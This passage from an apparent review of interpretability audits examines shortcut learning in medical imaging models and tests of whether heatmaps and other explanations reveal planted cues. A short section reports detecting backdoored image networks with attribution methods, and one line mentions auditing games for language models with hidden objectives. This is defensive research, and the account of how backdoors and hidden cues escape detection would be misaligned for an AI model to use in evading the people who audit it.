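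Take 100 pictures from Mount Sinai, 34 of them with pneumonia, and 263 from the NIH, 3 of them with pneumonia. These are roughly the proportions in the test set. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai picture a score of 1 and every NIH picture a score of 0. A random picture with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai with probability 34/37, and a random picture without it comes from the NIH with probability 260/326. The model therefore ranks the two correctly with probability 0.919 × 0.798 = 0.733. Both pictures come from the same hospital, which makes a tie, with probability 0.251. The AUC is

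$$0.733 + \frac{0.251}{2} \approx 0.86$$

After an external review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues tried such a model on the real test set and got 0.861.

The researchers then trained a second network to identify the hospital each picture came from. It was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH pictures and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures. A third network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures themselves.

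The heatmaps in the paper come from the network that identifies the hospital. They divide each image into 49 regions and estimate how strongly each region indicates the NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The corners contributed most, and in some images the brightest spot was a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. The heatmaps therefore suggest that the token is a cue to the hospital, but none in the paper connects it with a prediction of pneumonia.

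Zech and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect pneumonia uses which hospital an image came from. They trained a network on each of five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every sample, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
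|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the networks performed at the two hospitals and the worse they performed in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the improvement at the two hospitals is clear. This is good evidence that the networks depend on something that distinguishes the hospitals.

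The results from Zech and colleagues don't show which hospital cue the pneumonia model used. Nobody covered the metal token in the X-rays to see whether the pneumonia score changed, and the token may have been unnecessary because most of the image revealed the hospital. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in scanning, processing or file compression could also reveal the hospital. Experiments with artificial hospital tags can better isolate the effect of a single mark.

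The jointly trained network scored lower in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on, but its 0.815 there was still higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the networks trained on one hospital alone, although the uncertainty is large. Pooling the hospitals' data had inflated the network's score at those hospitals without any sign that it made the network worse elsewhere.

### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

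In 2020 many groups published models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly.

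They also had reason to suspect particular cues. All three had worked on *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), which trained a pneumonia model to ignore *view position* (whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front). They cited Zech's paper as finding that models can detect pneumonia from text on the film. This conflates two of that paper's results, since the pneumonia experiment varied the hospital and the evidence about marks on the film came from heatmaps of a different network.

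DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the published models, using one of two image collections, and tested them on both. The first collection combined 408 images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 from the NIH. The second came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The reported AUCs were above 0.99 on new images from the collection used in training, but 0.70 or 0.76 on the other collection, depending on which one the networks were trained on. Using simpler networks did not reduce the gap, nor did counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

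According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers looked for the individual shortcuts after they had seen these drops. They used an attribution method called *Expected Gradients*, which compares a picture $x$ with reference pictures $x'$ drawn from a collection $D$. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

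The method gradually blends the reference picture into the actual one, with $\alpha$ as the degree of blending, and measures how sensitive the output $f$ is to the pixel along the way. It multiplies that sensitivity by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two pictures and averages over many references. If the model were a weighted sum, a pixel with weight 2 that is 0.3 brighter than the average reference would score 0.6, and a pixel as bright as the average reference would score zero whatever its weight. Here the references were COVID-negative training pictures, so the scores describe how a picture's differences from them affect the output.

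Some heatmaps were bright on the lungs, where signs of the disease should be. Many were also bright on *laterality markers*, the letters or tokens that show left and right, and on arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The markers were a suspected cue, and the heatmaps supported that suspicion. The shoulders are closer to a discovery, because DeGrave and colleagues saw that the heatmaps often highlighted them and then hypothesized that the network responds to shoulders in the upper corners. But they already knew from the work on view position that a patient's posture might matter.

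They also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative pictures as positive ones and the reverse. Two more networks assessed whether the results looked real, and converting a picture to the other class and back had to restore the original. The redrawing changed the lungs, but often the markers and borders too. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn pictures to the opposite class. The classifiers must therefore depend on something in the changes, but because each picture changed in several ways at once, the test cannot show how much of the effect came from the lungs, the markers or the borders.

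DeGrave and colleagues got a more specific answer by editing one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and recorded the change in *log odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's probability of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
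|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from positive picture put on negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Marker from negative picture put on positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative picture moved to the top | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

No random patch lowered the positive picture's score as much as the marker did, and only four in a thousand raised the negative picture's score as much. Random patches are a better control than a simple before-and-after comparison because they account for the disturbance that any pasted patch causes. But they rarely contain sharp lettering, so a marker with no link to either source would have been a closer match.

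The first edit lowered the network's confidence from near certainty to about even odds, while the other two left its answer the same. As with the horse tag, these figures come from individual images, so they show that the network's output can depend on an edited feature but not how often it does. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from genuine signs of disease. They base that estimate on the models' drop in performance on data from elsewhere and on other cues that might work in both collections. They did not measure how much each cue contributes or trace how the network detects a marker.

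### What failure at another hospital can tell

In both of these cases, a drop in accuracy on outside data strengthened the suspicion before any heatmap did. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* gives an extreme example. Its networks separated COVID-19 from normal X-rays, and the researchers tested them on normal X-rays from a source left out of training. One network then had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.00, so it labelled practically every normal X-ray as COVID-19. One would expect this if it had learned to recognise the source of the normal X-rays in its training data and to call everything else COVID-19.

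A drop in performance at a second hospital can have causes other than a shortcut. The second hospital may have sicker patients, blurrier images or different labelling rules. At Mount Sinai, for example, Zech and colleagues counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals. A model can also do better at a second hospital if the cases there are clearer.

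Good performance on outside data does not rule out a shortcut either, because some cues appear at many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube, do well at every hospital and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise view position at hospitals they were not trained on. Ill patients often need the front-to-back view. In the Spanish collection, 58 per cent of the COVID-19 images had this view but only 5 per cent of the others did, and a model could use view position to predict COVID-19 wherever a similar difference exists.

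A heatmap that highlights the right area doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux, whose LRP heatmaps highlighted areas of the lung that radiologists had also marked as important. Their experiments still showed differences between internal and external performance, which they attributed to bias in the database.

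### Hip fractures and matched patients

Some of the same researchers next audited a hip-fracture model without using heatmaps. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues reported the audit in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They knew from the pneumonia work that a network could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and they asked what else it could detect in 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture.

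Networks could predict 19 facts besides the fracture from the image better than chance, including the patient's age, the scanner, and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for urgent orders, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. Facts about the hospital's procedures predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image.

These results made a shortcut plausible, since most of the facts were also associated with fracture. To test whether the fracture model used them, Badgeley and colleagues applied *matching*. They kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures, taking the closest available match for each. If both groups have the same mix of scanners and urgent orders, those facts no longer help predict fracture, and a model that detects the fracture itself should do about as well as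 before.

| How they chose the pictures without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient facts, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching by age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have missed the problem entirely.

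Matching is a comparison, not an intervention, because it changes neither the pictures nor the network. It could also lower the AUC by selecting harder examples, such as healthy hips in frail patients who look much like those with fractures. A second model helps to answer this objection. Badgeley and colleagues applied the procedure to a hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched pictures. However, they had fewer facts to match on, so this test was somewhat easier.

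The audit did not establish which of the facts mattered or which parts of the image revealed them. The model it examined was also unusually crude. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and kept only ten summary numbers. The scanner was the strongest influence on eight of the ten. This procedure was unlikely to preserve signs of a fine crack in a bone, whereas Gale and colleagues first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

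### Ink around a mole

Surgeons often mark suspicious skin with violet ink before cutting it out, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanoma than of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues tested this suspected cue in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), using a network trained on more than 120,000 skin images and already approved as a medical device in Europe.

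The test was as simple as Pfungst's alternating trials with Hans. Researchers photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink. Of the 107 harmless moles, the network wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent. It also caught all 23 melanomas with ink, against 22 without. Sensitivity-analysis heatmaps linked the blue markings with the extra errors, but the paired photographs would have been enough evidence of that link on their own.

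When the researchers cropped the inked pictures down to the mole, the network flagged only 3 harmless moles, compared with 17 in the clean photographs, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other distractions, or helped by making the mole larger. Winkler and colleagues also offer only a conjecture about the shortcut's origin, writing that a predominance of ink among the melanomas in the training images "may have induced" it.

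### Race in X-rays

The hardest case for heatmaps began when studies found that models reading chest X-rays made different errors for patients of different races, even when the X-ray was their only input. One possible explanation was that the models could recognise race, though radiologists generally believed that X-rays do not show it.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections of chest CT scans, and 0.81 on unseen mammograms from the collection used in training.

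This case differs from the others because race was the label itself. The experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, though they acknowledge that they did not measure any new disparity.

They then looked for the cue among several possible ones, including body build, breast density, bone density, disease, age, scanner and hospital. They tested some by trying to predict race from that factor alone, and others by removing information from the image.

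| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest parts, such as bone, suppressed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
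| Chest X-rays with the regions brightest in the heatmaps hidden | at least 0.67 |

None of the suspected cues predicts race with an AUC close to that of the full images. Networks trained on data from a single scanner or a single hospital still predicted race, which suggests that, unlike in the pneumonia case, they don't rely on differences between scanners or hospitals.

The heatmaps highlighted no region consistently. Hiding the highlighted areas lowered the AUC considerably, so they contained some of the relevant information, but enough remained elsewhere for the network to beat chance. Gichoya and colleagues also divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a network trained on a single square did almost as well as one trained on the whole image.

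These results are consistent with each other if the information is redundant. If each of nine squares is enough on its own, hiding one changes nothing, and a heatmap has no single place to highlight. The network that recognised hospitals could also do so from most regions of the picture alone. In that case a metal token happened to stand out, so the researchers could name a specific feature, but the race heatmaps showed nothing comparable.

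Filtering the pictures did not isolate the cue either. A *low-pass filter* keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a *high-pass filter* does the opposite. Networks could still predict race after strong filtering of either kind, even when high-pass filtering left a picture that the radiologists among the authors could not recognize as an X-ray. Reducing the resolution had little effect down to 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

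The researchers trained new networks on the filtered pictures and on the single squares. This kind of test can show that information about race survives in fine detail, but a network trained on ordinary X-rays may rely on something else. Checking that would require filtering the original network's input and measuring how its output changes. Even then, its accuracy might drop only because the filtered pictures differ from the ones it was trained on.

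The abstract says that the recognition of race "is not due to proxies". This is too strong, since the discussion section allows that a combination of body build, disease and other features could be partly responsible. One of the paper's experiments also gives some reason to doubt the claim. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75, far below the 0.94 to 0.97 of the main networks on the same database. The drop might have occurred because the main networks relied partly on disease, or because the training set was smaller, as balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

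Two later studies bear on the X-ray result but do not explain it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart and concluded that networks predicted race through known confounders. The networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race less well, and their accuracy on race fell at other institutions. This does not contradict the X-ray result, because heart ultrasound is a different kind of image, but it is a reason to keep looking for ordinary explanations. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, including Gichoya, report in *Bias in vital signs* (2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone. Routine measurements can therefore contain information about race even when there is no image to highlight.

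### Audits that found nothing

The published cases are a selected sample. A team that finds ink or tokens behind a model's success has a publishable result, while a team that computes a thousand heatmaps and sees nothing odd usually does not. Suppose 100 teams audit their models with heatmaps and 10 find a real shortcut. If 9 of those 10 publish, and only 3 of the other 90 do, readers see 9 successes in 12 papers, a rate of 75 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how common shortcuts are or how often heatmaps miss them.

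Researchers have published a few null results, usually alongside a positive one. The Australian hip-fracture model is one example, published as a contrast to the model that failed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* reports another. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images in a collection, the collection contains that cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This rules out those two cues in the three collections, but they may contain others that no detective tested for.

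Gichoya's paper is the more unusual exception because it reports at length on a failed search for a cue. It drew attention because the networks' performance was so surprising. A failed search for a cue in an ordinary model would have been much less likely to be published.

### The cases by the three jobs

Only an intervention counts as confirmation in this table.

| Case | What proposed the cue | What corroborated it | What confirmed dependence |
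|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Drop at another hospital; heatmaps for the token | Near-perfect recognition of the hospital | Varying pneumonia rates, for the hospital; nothing for the token |
| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Separate data sources and earlier work; heatmaps for the shoulders | Drop on outside data; heatmaps for the markers | Swapped markers and moved shoulders, in individual pictures |
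| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | Earlier work on hospitals | Recognition of scanners; matched test pictures | Nothing, though matching comes close |
| Skin cancer (Winkler and colleagues) | The researchers' prior suspicion | Heatmaps | Photographs of the same moles with and without ink |
| Race (Gichoya and colleagues) | A list of suspects; heatmaps added none | Nothing conclusive | Nothing; the cue is unidentified |

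## Experiments with planted cues

Experimenters can plant a cue so that an audit has a known right answer. They add a mark to the training pictures that share one label, confirm that the trained model depends on the mark, and then test whether an explanation of the model reveals it. If they also train a model without the mark, they can measure the rate of false alarms, which was not possible in the case reports. Auditing games for language models use the same design, with a hidden objective instead of a mark.

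### The husky and the wolf

The best-known planted cue is the snow used in an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented an attribution method called LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides random sets of them and records the model's prediction each time. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions and uses each patch's weight as its score.

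"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on people using a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. The researchers chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers therefore knew the cue before they computed any explanation, and they tested whether other people would notice it.

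The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

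| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may have come from the procedure. Every student answered twice, and no comparison group saw the photographs a second time without the explanations. Hearing the same questions again suggests to students that they missed something. The experiment also had no classifier trained without the planted cue, so the explanations might have lowered trust in a good model too.

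The ten photographs also made the task easier than a real audit, because an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't choose pictures that expose it. The two mistakes nearly reveal the cue, and 12 students named it from the predictions alone, though all of them also suggested other patterns.

Another experiment in the same paper used a naturally occurring fault. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, in which headers and authors' names often give away the answer, and the other on posts from which the researchers had removed many of these words by hand. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0). People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, saw explanations of both classifiers side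 by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

In a follow-up, similar participants marked words in the explanations that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting these words and retraining, the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the participants did not know existed. Nobody had told them which words to distrust, so this is some evidence that explanations can expose an unsuspected cue. It helped that the cues were words, which a reader can easily recognise as irrelevant to religion. In the side-by-side test, people also had a better model for comparison, which auditors seldom have.

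### Planting a cue is not enough

A model may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. If every X-ray from a cancer centre has a timestamp, a network might learn to use the timestamp or to recognise tumours. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the timestamp is wrong only if the network uses it. The model may likewise not have used the grey patch that Anders and colleagues added to aeroplane pictures.

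Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in earlier benchmarks (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). Adebayo and others (2020) had edited photographs of dogs and birds so that the background matched the label, and assumed that a correct heatmap would highlight only the background. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data did well when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. They raised a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which had reported that some attribution methods produce more false alarms than others.

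Their remedy is to randomize the labels. In a task with two labels, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. On average, a model that ignores the cue can be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time. With $r = 0.5$, only the cue predicts the new labels, so a model that scores 95 per cent must be using it. The chance of reaching that score by luck is about 1 in 50,000 on a test of 20 pictures, the same as guessing at least 19 of 20 coin tosses, and is far smaller on a longer test.

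This guarantee makes the experiment less realistic, because at $r = 0.5$ the network has nothing else to learn. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept more of the original task. To datasets of film reviews and online comments, they added examples in which artificial words determined the label. Models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7 per cent on a test set that only those words could solve, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. The lower score shows that nothing else in the texts was enough to solve the test set, so the models trained on the mixture had learned the planted words.

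### Tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who do not know what the cue is. They saw a conflict between success stories, such as the husky study, and other studies in which people struggled to find faults with explanations. (They describe the husky study as showing that Inception-V3, a large image network, relied on snow. In fact Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a simple classifier on features from one early layer of an Inception network, with photographs chosen to teach it the shortcut.)

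The experiments used three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. In each experiment, the training pictures with one chosen label contained one of three planted cues: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on the X-rays labelled "pre-puberty".

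To check that a model had learned the cue, they computed a *spurious score*. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the label that the model gives to a clean picture $x$, and let $j$ be the label that goes with the cue. Then

$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model gives 160 clean X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty". If pasting in the tag changes 144 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 144/160, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every label.

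This is the same intervention as pasting the horse tag onto a sports car, but applied to a whole set of pictures to produce a rate. The cut-offs limit the experiment to models that depend on a cue heavily or hardly at all. They exclude cues with moderate influence, which an auditor might well meet in practice.

### What the measures compare

The paper tests four attribution methods. Plain gradients are the sensitivity analysis described earlier, and SmoothGrad averages them over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients works like the Expected Gradients of the COVID-19 study, but with a black image as its only reference. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

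Each measure compares two heatmaps by the *structural similarity index*, which is 1 for identical heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for plain gradients with the tag in the bone-age task. The "ideal heatmap" highlights only the tag.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Similarity | Meaning of a high value |
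|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Flawed model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | The method finds the tag |
| Unknown cue | Flawed and clean models on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | The flawed model looks normal |
| False alarm | Clean and flawed models on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | The clean model looks flawed |
| False alarm against the ideal | Clean model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | The clean model seems to use the tag |

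The first and last rows are the easiest to compare because both use the ideal heatmap. The flawed model's heatmaps resembled it somewhat more than the clean model's did, 0.65 against 0.56. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag, because much of that brightness also appears with the clean model. With dog breeds, the clean model's plain gradients scored higher than the flawed model's, 0.76 against 0.71, so on that task a close match to the tag was no reason to think the model relied on it.

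Guided backpropagation found the tag in the hand X-rays best, with a score of 0.81, but it also had the highest false-alarm figures, 0.68 and 0.61. An auditor who chose a method by how clearly it highlighted known cues would have picked the one most likely to raise a false alarm.

All four methods did badly with the blurred background. Even on the known-cue measure, none scored above 0.21 for bone age or 0.35 for dog breeds. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the appendix seems to report the same bone-age comparison and gives 0.70 for plain gradients. If the low figures are right, knowing what to look for was not enough to detect a cue without a sharp outline.

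### The missing clean model

The unknown-cue measure is meant for a practitioner who has only clean pictures to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues write that when the value is high, the method is unlikely to alert her. But 0.37 is low by their own rule of thumb, so the flawed and clean models' heatmaps did differ, even on X-rays without a tag. Taken at face value, this result favours heatmaps, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no indication of an unknown tag.

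The conclusion may still be right, for a reason the number doesn't measure. A practitioner has only one model, and no version trained without the tags to compare it with. If its heatmap shows faint specks over the bones of a hand, she can't tell whether the other version's specks would be different. The heatmap might therefore contain a trace of the fault that she can't recognise.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag, because two clean networks trained from different random starting weights will produce somewhat different heatmaps too. The flawed model's figure would be a clear warning if two such networks had a similarity of 0.9, but unremarkable if their similarity were 0.37. The paper's tables do not give this baseline.

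The unknown-cue measure also equates not knowing about a cue with not having it in the pictures. Nobody suspected the horse tag, for example, but the revealing heatmap came from a tagged picture. That case is closer to the paper's known-cue measure, on which plain gradients did fairly well. The unknown-cue measure fits a harder situation, such as a hospital that buys a model and tests it on its own X-rays, none of which have the tag.

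### Comparing a model with a dozen normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, included the baseline. They trained 12 ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting point, and compared each suspect network with all of them. If $z$ is the suspect's heatmap for a picture, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the ordinary networks' heatmaps and $d$ is a measure of visual distance, the anomaly score is

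$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The score is the average distance between the suspect's heatmap and those of the ordinary networks, divided by the average distance between the ordinary networks' heatmaps. If the suspect's heatmap is 0.3 away from the ordinary ones on average, and the ordinary ones are 0.2 apart, the score is 1.5. The method detects a suspect if its average score over 50 ordinary test pictures is higher than that of every ordinary network.

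The experiments covered 24 suspect networks, four of which had a planted cue. Between a tenth and all of the training pictures for these four had the number of the correct label printed in the bottom right corner. Six other networks had a backdoor. The table includes Grad-CAM, which highlights large regions of the picture, and *caricatures*, which are synthetic pictures of what a layer of the network responds to.

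| Method | Networks with a printed number detected | Networks with a backdoor detected |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Caricatures | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The Integrated Gradients result is a counterexample to the claim that heatmaps never reveal anything about a cue missing from the pictures. But four networks are a small sample, and a thirteenth ordinary network would have the highest score by luck about one time in 13. The method that did best on printed numbers did worst on backdoors, so an auditor who did not know the kind of fault would not know which method to choose. No method detected any of the three networks that had never seen a particular label, or the one trained on pictures with blurred faces.

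Detection here means only that the network looks unusual. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly scores could be used to identify the pictures on which a network behaves abnormally, such as those with a printed number. For Integrated Gradients, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.85 for three of the four networks, but 0.42, worse than guessing, for the one that had seen the number on every training picture. Over half of all their results on this test were between 0.4 and 0.6. They recommend *counterauditing*, in which auditors regularly plant faulty models to check that an audit finds them.

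### A detector trained on explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo's paper, arguing that its similarity figures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between different types of explanation. To illustrate this, they tested the measures on artificial heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, only slightly below the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap.

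Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The two papers presumably scale their heatmaps differently. If so, one study's rule of thumb for "moderate" similarity may not apply to another study.

In place of a similarity, Cardozo and colleagues use a second classifier as the auditor:

1. For each cue, train 100 flawed models and 100 clean ones.
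2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a detector to tell from a single explanation whether its model is flawed.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new pictures.

The detector's accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*. Half right means that the detector found nothing useful in the explanations. The idea comes from information theory. In bits, the lowest loss that any detector can reach is

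$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if flawed and clean models produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. The authors report accuracy because their detectors were rarely good enough to approach this limit.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole picture. The table gives the detector's accuracy with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. "Unrelated" pictures do not contain the cue and do not have the label paired with it.

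| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the detector could nearly always identify a flawed model from its heatmap of an unrelated picture. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown cues, but that people do not perceive it. This fits the difficulty with the figure of 0.37, since heatmaps can differ in ways that nobody can read.

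However, the word "unknown" applies only loosely to these experiments. The detector learned from 70 models with a planted square and then looked for a square in others, so the people who trained it had to know the cue. A detector trained on squares would be more useful to an auditor if it also caught models that rely on stripes, but the reported scores do not cover that case. We also cannot infer much about X-rays from results on toy shapes, particularly when the accuracy for the square differed so much between two toy collections.

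It is also unclear what the detector picks up. It did slightly better than chance on unrelated pictures, even with explanations that list the concepts a model has recognised, and the authors have no clear hypothesis for why. Training with a planted cue may change a network in ways that have little to do with how it uses the cue.

### Concepts and influential examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't use heatmaps. One is a *concept-based* method called TCAV. The user collects pictures that share a concept, such as a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these pictures from others, then measures how sensitive a label's score is to a change in that direction.

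When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV showed that the model depended on them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It performed poorly on the blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones and joints, the flawed model looked like the clean one. TCAV can therefore test for a suspected cue but can't identify one the user hasn't thought of.

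A related method, ACE, is meant to avoid this by cutting pictures into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. In the researchers' trial, the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

*Training-point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a model's output for a given picture. For a tagged picture, the flawed models' lists contained more tagged examples, so a user who chose such a picture might notice the tag. But a common quality measure for these lists, the share of examples with the same label as the picture, was higher for flawed models than for clean ones, so an auditor who relied on it would have found the flawed models more reassuring.

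### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The same paper reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

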